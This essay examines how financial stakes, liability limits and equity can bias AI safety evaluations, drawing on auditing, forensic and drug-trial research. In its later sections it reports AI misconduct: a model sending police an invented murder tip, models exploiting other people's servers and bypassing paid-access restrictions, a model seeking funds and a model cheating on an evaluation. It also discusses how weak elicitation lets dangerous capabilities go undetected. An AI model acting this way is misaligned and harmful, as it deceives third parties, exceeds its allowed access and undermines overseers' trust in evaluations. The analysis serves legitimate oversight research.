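Suppose a model could cause $10 billion of harm, and the developer is liable for all of it. One developer has $1 billion in assets and another has $200 million. The figures in the table are invented, and each total is the cost of a precaution plus the average loss.

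| Spending on precaution | Chance of disaster | Cost counting all the harm | Cost to developer with $1 billion | Cost to developer with $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | $400 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $210 million | $30 million | $14 million |
| $60 million | 1% | $160 million | $70 million | $62 million |
| $130 million | 0.5% | $180 million | $135 million | $131 million |

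If we count all the harm, the developer should spend $60 million. With assets of $1 billion, it does best to spend only $10 million, which leaves the chance of disaster twice as high. With $200 million, it does best to spend nothing. A thorough safety evaluation is one of the precautions a developer can buy, so a developer in this position will probably buy less evaluation than the public needs.

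The same problem undermines the scoring rule. Suppose the database puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe this year at 1%, and the evaluator agrees. She earns nothing if she leaves the number unchanged. If she lowers it to 1 in 10,000, again at $1 million for each tenfold change, she gains about $4,300 if there is no catastrophe and owes $2 million if there is one. On average she would lose about $16,000, so an evaluator who can pay the $2 million will be honest. But an evaluator who owns only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so she gains about $2,300 on average by lying. Lying is profitable on average for anyone with less than about $430,000.

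The insurance that Knuteson expected authors to carry wouldn't solve this by itself. People who can't pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium covers losses they would never have to pay for. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, therefore considers compulsory insurance as well as a minimum asset requirement.

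Small companies are the most exposed to large claims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young firms that use AI to give legal help to thousands of people at little cost. If the software makes the same mistake for everyone, the firm's assets may cover very little of the damage. Many of these firms also limit their liability in their terms of service. Specialist AI evaluators are small too. METR raised $71 million in commitments this year, which would cover less than 0.5% of a $20 billion claim.

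Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that insurers will cover for one company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have left instead. These finances are already out of date, and a real catastrophe could cost much more than $20 billion.

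Even so, Trout concludes that a lack of assets isn't the main reason developers take too little care. A company that goes bankrupt also loses all its future profits, so if lawsuits are the most likely cause of bankruptcy, its owners may be more careful than Shavell's model predicts, and sometimes more careful than they need to be. But an AI start-up that is losing money may be more likely to fail from falling behind its competitors than from lawsuits. Spending money and time on precautions then makes failure more likely, and its owners may take even less care than the model predicts.

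### Betting against an evaluation

The chance to profit from corrections protects Knuteson's database even when an author is biased. To correct a safety evaluation this way, a challenger needs to be able to test the model and find someone to bet against.

Developers control most of the access to their models. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators can learn about the models and given them very little time to finish. Invited evaluators get at least some access, but uninvited sceptics can't examine an unreleased model or check what a developer says about using it internally. After release, anyone can test the public version and contradict the developer. This is a real check on false claims, but by then the developer has already acted on the evaluation.

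Short selling is the closest thing to an open bet. An investor who thinks a publicly traded developer's safety claims are false can borrow its shares, sell them, publish the evidence, and buy them back for less if the price falls. This gives outsiders a reason to look for hidden dangers, but only those that would lower the share price.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

The best argument for applying Knuteson's idea to AI safety is that developers and their shareholders also suffer when a product proves dangerous. The developer can lose customers and lawsuits, and its share price can collapse. By this argument, a developer that pays for flattering evaluations is only fooling itself, like an oil company that pays geologists to overstate how much oil they expect to find.

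There is good evidence that this is partly true. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators penalized companies for financial misconduct between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators then normally announced a case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Armour and colleagues could therefore separate the cost of the fine from the damage to the company's reputation. The damage to reputation was on average nearly nine times the fine.

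But this happened only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, for example through money laundering, the announcement had no effect on share prices. Armour and colleagues had predicted this difference. Customers who learn that a company cheated people like them will leave or demand better terms, but they have no reason to do so if the victims were strangers. Earlier studies, mostly American, had found the same pattern. These findings concern ordinary corporate misconduct, so they may not predict how investors would react to a disaster that killed thousands of people. The damage to reputation was also smaller for larger companies, which is discouraging given the size of some AI developers.

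The argument about shareholders works well for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to the product. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, in which a language model presents invented claims as fact. Customers notice these errors and hesitate to use the models for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would win a lot of business. An evaluator who hid such a problem would do the developer a disservice, and customers would soon find out.

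It works less well when the victims are outsiders, even if the harm is frequent. One of Trout's examples is a model that reproduces copyrighted material. The customer who receives the text may be happy with it, so the developer has little to fear except a lawsuit from the copyright owner. Lawsuits depend on tracing the harm to its source, and a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that even a provider's own customers would find it hard to prove that an AI system caused their loss and that the provider was at fault.

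Rare disasters are a problem even when customers are the victims. Trout imagines a coding assistant that introduces a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The developer would suffer afterwards, but customers can't tell beforehand which assistant is less likely to do this, so a safer one doesn't sell better.

The argument is weakest for rare disasters that harm outsiders. In another of Trout's examples, a model escapes during testing, before it has any customers, and commits several major cybercrimes. Bankruptcy would limit the developer's losses, and its competitors' reputations would suffer too. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, and argues that a similar accident in AI would hurt the whole industry. Each developer therefore has less reason than the industry as a whole to pay for prevention.

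As evidence that developers neglect such risks, Trout cites news reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures only expert opinion, and the companies that rushed their tests might have reached the same verdict with more time. But the reports fit the incentives, because customers are unlikely to notice that a developer has rushed a test for a disaster that hasn't happened.

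## How a financial stake can change a result without a lie

An evaluator who rushes a test can still truthfully report everything it found. Evaluators make many choices before they form a belief about the result, and one who prefers a particular answer can make all of those choices in good faith and still reach that answer more often than the evidence justifies. Scoring rules, however, are designed for evaluators who already know what they believe and only have to decide whether to say it.

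### The choices inside one evaluation

OpenAI uses a written framework to decide which dangers to test for. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A company might have sensible reasons for such a change. For instance, it might think manipulation depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself. But an evaluator who faithfully follows the new list of critical risks will have nothing to report about manipulation, however good the model is at it.

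A test also needs a pass mark. Anthropic drew a line for Claude Opus 5.5 between helping with known biological weapons and helping with novel ones, but no single score marks that line. Suppose that human experts get 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and a model gets 55%. The model counts as safe if the threshold for danger is matching the experts, but not if the threshold is coming within ten points of them. Both rules are reasonable, and someone who chooses between them after seeing the score may well find the convenient one more persuasive.

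Evaluators then have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing no takeover. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%. Less effort usually makes a model look safer, because a test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same result as a test of a model that lacks it.

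Fine-tuning, one of the more expensive kinds of elicitation, means training the model further on specialized examples to see what a determined person could get out of it. The Decoder, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reported that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for its o3-mini model included a result showing that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but no such result for newer models.

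The Financial Times investigation *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) was mainly about how much time testers had. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, they had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 OpenAI was giving them days, which one tester called reckless. A former technical employee also criticized the company for testing versions of a model that were still in development. OpenAI answered that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Automation may well have done so, but automated tests are probably better at finding the problems their designers had in mind than at finding new ones.

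David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before resigning in 2026. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he believed was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson criticized the pace and the culture, but he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

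Grading leaves room for judgment too. METR, for example, had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The grades then have to be interpreted, and Kalkar and colleagues list interpretation among the things that developers largely control. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or only because it got stuck before reaching the part that required it, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's industrial simulation.

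Finally, someone chooses which results to publish. Evaluators and developers sometimes argue over redaction, the removal of information from a report at the developer's request. But many omissions cause no argument, because nobody outside knows the test took place.

### Reporting the best of three

These choices matter most when someone makes them after seeing results. Suppose a model is dangerous and an evaluator could use any of three reasonable test designs, each with an independent 70% chance of flagging the danger. An evaluator who picks one design in advance will give the model a clean result 30% of the time.

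Now suppose she tries all three designs and reports the most favourable result. The model gets a clean result unless every design flags it. The probability that all three flag it is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the chance of a clean result is 1 − 0.343, or about 66%.

| Designs that flag the dangerous model | Probability | Most favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | Dangerous |
| Two | 44.1% | Clean |
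| One | 18.9% | Clean |
| None | 2.7% | Clean |

In about two-thirds of the cases in which she reports a clean result, two of the three designs had found the danger.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety when the evaluator chooses which result to report. Suppose each design would wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A clean result from one design chosen in advance should make the reader 75% confident that the model is safe. If the reader knows that the evaluator reported the most favorable of three results, that confidence should be 60%.

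An evaluator can do this without intending to. She gets a worrying result, looks for a flaw in the test, finds one because most tests have flaws, then redesigns the test and tries again. A reassuring result doesn't prompt the same search. If she is willing to try three designs and stops at the first clean result, the chance of a clean report is again 66%, and she will sincerely believe that she has discarded one or two faulty tests. That figure holds only if the designs miss the danger independently. If all three always agreed, trying more of them would not change the chance of a clean report. Real tests of the same model probably fall between these two cases.

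### Experts who did not notice their own bias

In American courts, either side can hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts' assessments depend on which side hires them.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard scoring tools. In return, the experts would come back a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who accepted, 108 came back. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They then scored the same three main files, which came from real cases. Only four of the 108 guessed that they were in an experiment.

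One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more conventionally signals danger. Two researchers scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. In the experiment, the prosecution's experts scored all three offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When Murrie and colleagues compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary variation should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3%.

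The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers could not have caused the difference by picking experts who already leaned their way. The effect was weaker on the second tool, the Static-99, which is more structured and requires less subjective judgment, as Palo Alto University notes in an article on training psychologists. This is discouraging for AI evaluations, since Anthropic has said its own verdicts rely increasingly on subjective judgment.

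When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores, the experts all thought the bias affected other people rather than themselves. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. Some were right about themselves, because not every expert gave biased scores, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

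The experiment does not isolate the effect of money. Each expert earned $100 per file whatever the score, so the groups differed only in which side they thought they were on, and perhaps in whose repeat business they hoped for. A ban on payments that depend on the findings, like the one in the AI evaluators' open letter, would therefore not have prevented the bias. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it measured how much the two sides' scores differed, but not how far either side's scores were from an unbiased score.

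Company auditors are in a similar position for much longer. The companies they audit hire and pay them, and can fire them (*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, MIT Sloan Management Review). *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

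If auditors don't know they are biased, the usual remedies of moral appeals and the threat of punishment will not work well. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticized regulators for treating the problem as deliberate corruption, which those remedies might prevent. At the time, some of the largest auditing firms earned up to 70% of their revenue from services other than auditing, including consulting for the companies they audited.

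Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party biased both, and the two were consistent. If people had merely been telling the party what it wanted to hear, their private judgments should have been unbiased, especially when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

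This is a problem for Knuteson's scheme, because a scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe but doesn't show them when their beliefs have become biased. Suppose the evidence justifies a 0.6 probability that a model is safe, but an evaluator's loyalties have led her to believe 0.8. She reports 0.8 because she thinks it will earn her the most. If each tenfold change in probability is worth $1 million, the mistake costs her about $45,000 on average. She might notice such losses and correct the bias if she made hundreds of forecasts and soon learned the outcomes, but she would have little chance to if she assessed only a few models a year for rare catastrophes.

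Nelson drew a different lesson for auditing, arguing that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had used such arguments to protect its income. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* (2009) examined the theory with 80 experienced auditors and also attributed the profession's failures mainly to unintentional bias. But it used a hypothetical scenario, which is weak evidence of how auditors behave with a real client.

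### What happens when manufacturers sponsor drug trials

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship than AI does. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical research, published the latest version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

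Cochrane found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. By the first figure, if 50 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low.

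The standard checks for biased methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias entered when researchers interpreted the results. The question closest to AI safety is whether sponsorship makes products look safer, and the review included only four papers on it, of very low quality, which were not enough to answer it.

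Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. This ruled out the explanation that companies get better results simply because they test better drugs. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

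Oostrom found that antidepressants and antipsychotics looked 49% more effective in trials sponsored by their own manufacturer. Every trial in the sample was randomized and double-blind, and observable differences in patients and trial design did not explain the gap. Most of the gap arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if they made the manufacturer's drug look good. Each published trial could therefore be accurate while the published record as a whole was misleading.

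This is similar to reporting the best of three tests, and registering tests in advance might reduce it. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and the effect of sponsorship then shrank, though Oostrom cautions that other things changed in the same period. An AI evaluator could register its test designs and pass marks before it starts, although new models often behave in ways that make a planned test unsuitable.

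### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Researchers' personal financial ties to companies are also associated with favourable results. Research by Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues, described in Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials*, found that more than half of the lead investigators in one set of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Those with ties were more likely to report positive results, even after adjusting for who had funded the trial. The ties may have influenced the investigators, but the companies may also have sought out investigators whose work already favoured their drugs.

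The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this second possibility in 2017 and called it industrial selection. The researchers in their model are honest but use different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the researchers whose methods suit it, without asking them to change anything. With more money they run more studies, so their results make up more of what others read. They also have more influence over who enters the field and which methods newcomers learn. The field gradually moves towards the company's preferred conclusion.

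One example comes from research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and others by whether patients lived longer. Manufacturers funded the first group, whose method was reasonable at the time. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

A much simpler calculation than Holman and Bruner's, with invented figures, shows how this could work in AI evaluation. Suppose 100 evaluators each write one report a year on dangerous models. Half use a strict method that flags 80% of these models, and half use a lenient method that flags 40%. Developers then fund only the lenient evaluators, who can now each write three reports a year. Each new generation of evaluators adopts the two methods in proportion to how many reports used each one.

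| Stage | Strict evaluators | Lenient evaluators | Strict reports | Lenient reports | Share of reports that flag the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| Funding begins | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50% |
| Second generation | 25 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 44% |
| Third generation | 10 | 90 | 10 | 270 | 41% |

Every report in the table is honest. *What, Me Worry?* cites Holman and Bruner's model as an example of an effect that occurs only at the social level, so investigating individual researchers for misconduct would not detect it.

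If frontier AI works like this, developers will tend to hire, pay and give access to evaluators whose methods raise fewer alarms, and those methods will spread. This is only a prediction. Access to unreleased models could have the same effect as money, because evaluators who get it can publish more and train more people. Resignations could have a similar effect inside companies if the most worried employees are the most likely to leave.

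The prediction could easily be wrong. A developer that wants to reassure sceptical customers may prefer a strict evaluator, whose approval is more convincing. A developer that sells its model for defensive security work may welcome a test that shows how well the model can hack. A study could check the prediction by having evaluators whom developers invite and evaluators whom they turn away test the same public model, and seeing whether the invited ones flag fewer problems.

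### Unpaid evaluators have motives too

Someone who takes no money from a developer may still want a particular answer. Academics want publications and promotion, and a nonprofit may raise money more easily when its findings are alarming. Many people also come to AI safety with strong views about how dangerous AI is.

Sincerely caring about the truth does not solve this problem. In *On Fraud*, Bright (2016) examined the idea that scientists would commit less fraud if they cared more about truth and less about credit. In Bright's model, each scientist's experiment points to one answer to a question, but the scientist can publish a different one. The field then settles on an answer, and support from another scientist never lowers an answer's chance of being adopted. Credit-seekers want the field to adopt whatever they published, while truth-seekers want it to adopt the right answer, whoever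 published it.

A truth-seeker has a reason to lie if she is convinced that her experiment gave the wrong answer and her paper could decide what the field believes. She then does best to report the result she didn't get. Bright shows that when fraud has a small downside, a pure credit-seeker would sometimes report honestly where a truth-seeker would not. Caring about the truth may still reduce fraud among scientists who are very confident in their own experiments.

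When a test finds no danger, an evaluator who is sure that advanced AI threatens everyone can make the result look more worrying without inventing anything. She can put more effort into elicitation, lower the score at which a model counts as dangerous, or emphasize the test's limitations. An evaluator who is sure that the fears are exaggerated can make the opposite choices.

The evidence does not show whether a developer's money biases evaluations more than a strong conviction does. Oostrom measured only financial incentives, partly because it is easier to tell which drug a company wants to succeed than which one an academic does, so the comparison trials, which had no manufacturer's money, may have biases of their own. The experiments on forensic experts and on affiliation show that taking a side can change what people sincerely conclude, and a person can take a side without being paid.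 But developers' financial interests mostly favour release, so the biases they cause will tend to add up across evaluators. People with opposing convictions about AI can at least catch one another's mistakes, if developers give both camps access to the models.

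## Evaluators employed by the developer and holding its shares

A developer's own employees have better access to its models than any outsider. They can test a system while it is still in training, read internal logs and question the engineers who built it. They also write the system card and the risk report, the two documents from which the public learns most about the models' dangers. In the risk report, the developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Many of the people who write these documents own shares in the company.

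### Salary, shares and a stock market listing

AI start-ups generally pay safety staff like other technical staff, with a salary and equity. The equity vests, meaning it becomes the employee's to keep, in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally gives up whatever hasn't vested. Some employees receive shares, while others receive options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. News that moves the share price usually changes the value of an option by a larger percentage. If an employee can buy a $100 share for $80, exercising the option gains her $20, and a 2% fall in the share price reduces that gain by a tenth.

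Giving evaluators equity has much the same effect as the findings-dependent pay that outside evaluators rejected in their open letter. An employee's contract doesn't tie pay to findings, but a finding that holds back an important model will probably lower the value of the company, and therefore of the employee's shares.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator owns $4 million in vested shares and must recommend releasing a model now or delaying it for three months to fix a safeguard. The delay would lower the share price by 2%, costing her $80,000. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and the delay would remove that chance. Her expected loss from an immediate release is $40,000, so on average she is $40,000 better off if the company releases the model now. She would gain financially from a delay only if the chance of disaster were above 2%.

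| Evaluator's position | Loss if the company delays | Expected loss if it releases now | Net cost to her of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $4 million in shares for years | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Owns $4 million in shares, sells after six months | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Has already sold all but $200,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Receives only cash | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row assumes that the disaster is equally likely at any time in the two years after release. Someone who sells her shares after six months avoids three-quarters of that risk, so she gains financially from a delay only if the chance of disaster is above 8%. None of these figures includes harm to anyone outside the company.

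Before a stock market listing, employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so most of them have no choice but to be in the first row. After a listing they can sell to anyone, typically after a waiting period of about six months. A cautious evaluator can then sell nearly everything and move to the third row. Another may start to care about the price on the day she plans to sell, which puts her in the second row.

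American law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. An evaluator who discovers a danger therefore can't sell her shares before the company announces it, unless she arranged the sale in advance, so she will lose money on the announcement like any other shareholder. On the other hand, shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, which gives its lawyers a reason to check its safety claims, though they may also advise it to publish fewer of them.

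### Whether safety staff should hold equity

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave. In the public discussion of his move, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic thought that anyone evaluating whether further training or release is safe should take the basic precaution of not standing to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests otherwise. People can barely measure AI risk, so it will seldom be obvious that human survival is at stake in a particular case. The critic argued that even honourable people tend to rationalize when the facts are this ambiguous.

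Carlsmith acknowledged that equity could bias a safety evaluation and could also make an employee want something other than what is best for the world. He thought the problem was worst among the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. But he was not willing to turn down so much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he also wanted the security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall.

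Another Anthropic employee went further, arguing that equity had a tiny effect on his judgment compared with his friends, his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job. He said he didn't notice his shares influencing him when he argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money. A third participant answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. The experiment on forensic psychologists gives some support to the third participant, because the experts didn't notice their bias, and to the employee, because their fees didn't depend on their scores.

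Most evaluators have little influence on a release, which weakens the financial incentive. If the evaluator in the first row of the table can raise the chance of a delay by only ten percentage points, recommending one costs her $4,000 on average, not $40,000. She might well value a clear conscience more than that. The official who makes the final decision bears the full cost and probably owns more shares.

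Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. The employee had made a binding pledge of half his equity to charity, and acknowledged that the pledged money was still a source of bias. He argued that his colleagues would give far larger sums to similar causes, so he would want Anthropic to succeed for charitable reasons whether or not he had shares himself. That is a reason not to single him out, but it also means that refusing equity would leave much of his bias in place. Anthropic increases the amounts involved by matching relatively early employees' donations of up to half their equity three to one. If the evaluator in the example pledged $2 million in shares and Anthropic matched them with shares, the charities would receive $8 million. A 2% fall in the share price would cost the charities $160,000, twice what she would lose on her whole holding if she kept it.

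Some participants thought equity could make a warning more convincing. An employee who tells colleagues that a delay will cost her money too may persuade them more easily than someone with nothing to lose. This probably works better inside a company than outside it, where many people already suspect AI developers talk about extinction because it is good for business.

The participants discussed several alternatives:

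- The developer could pay everyone in cash. This is the only option that covers the leaders, but a start-up would need far more cash, and employees who want a share of the growth could go to a competitor.
- It could pay only the safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable to that of their colleagues. "Comparable" is hard to define, because shares that matched a cash salary when the company granted them may be worth ten times as much three years later.
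- It could pay safety staff less than others. Carlsmith warned that this would push researchers who care about both safety and money towards jobs making the models more capable.
- Safety staff could refuse equity voluntarily, perhaps under pressure from their peers. The most scrupulous would then pay the most, and the others would keep their shares.
- They could divest, by selling their shares or giving them up irrevocably. Selling is difficult before a listing and easy after one.

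Paying cash instead of shares, at a comparable total, looks like the best of these options for the few people who write or approve risk reports. It removes their direct stake in the share price without making safety work a worse career. But it wouldn't affect their loyalty to colleagues or their need to keep the job, and the executives who read their reports would still own shares.

### Equity that depended on silence

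In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

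An ordinary shareholder loses money from a warning only if the warning lowers the share price. Under these agreements, a former employee could have lost all their equity for criticizing the developer, even if the criticism was true or had no effect on the price.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual. The threat may have worked without anyone carrying it out, because people who kept quiet to protect their equity gave OpenAI no reason to take it.

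California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Since January 2026, developers may not use a contract or a threat of retaliation to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect an evaluator who takes the same concern to a newspaper, and it offers whistleblowers no reward.

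Anthropic describes three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy. Confidential channels can reduce an employee's fear of losing her job, but they don't keep her and her colleagues from losing money on their shares if the company acts on her report and its value falls.

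### Disclosures that embarrassed the company

Employees with equity sometimes publish things that hurt their employer. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

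Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) dates the incident to July 18. The police had treated the tip as spam and never investigated it, so they might never have learned its source if Anthropic hadn't told them. The same report described models exploiting software flaws on other people's servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

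This is evidence of candour, because Anthropic could easily have stayed silent. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police complained that Anthropic took two months to tell them about the incident. The disclosure also didn't require Anthropic to withdraw or delay a product. Equity matters most when a finding would force such a step, and a company could be frank about embarrassing incidents but still go easy on the evaluations that decide its release dates.

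An earlier disclosure shows how honest staff can leave something out. By August 2026 Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether these were the only incidents and how one model had tried to obtain funds. Anthropic (2026) then disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the search had missed a set with internet access. Employees found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

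Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while preparing evidence that an outsider had requested. Without that request, they might have found it much later or never. Nothing here suggests that anyone hid it.

Employees can also be frank about the industry as a whole. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, but judged current models low-risk. Someone protecting the value of Anthropic shares would be unlikely to volunteer that extinction estimate. His judgment of current models is the one that affects whether Anthropic can sell them, and it favours the company. Hubinger may well be right about both, but we can't infer from his candour about the future that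 his judgment of today's models is unbiased.

### Two resignations

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years. Coxon's social media posts on the danger of AI reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes his explanation of the problem: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

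Coxon gave up his equity, so it is hard to argue that he spoke out for money. His decision also shows that employees can lose money by leaving. An employee with the same worries but a mortgage and two years of vesting ahead might stay and argue her case internally. The company would keep a useful critic, but the public might not hear from her.

A few weeks later David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, resigned too. OpenAI has grown so quickly that after three and a half years he was one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its safeguards after problems appear, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing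 rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and blamed the culture again in an interview with Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson resigned soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues deciding how much to tell outsiders would have noticed them.

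The two resignations are good evidence that people close to the work felt pressure to move fast. They are weaker evidence about honesty, since a rushed report can still match what its authors believe. They also don't isolate the effect of equity, because a developer that paid everyone in cash would still be racing its competitors.

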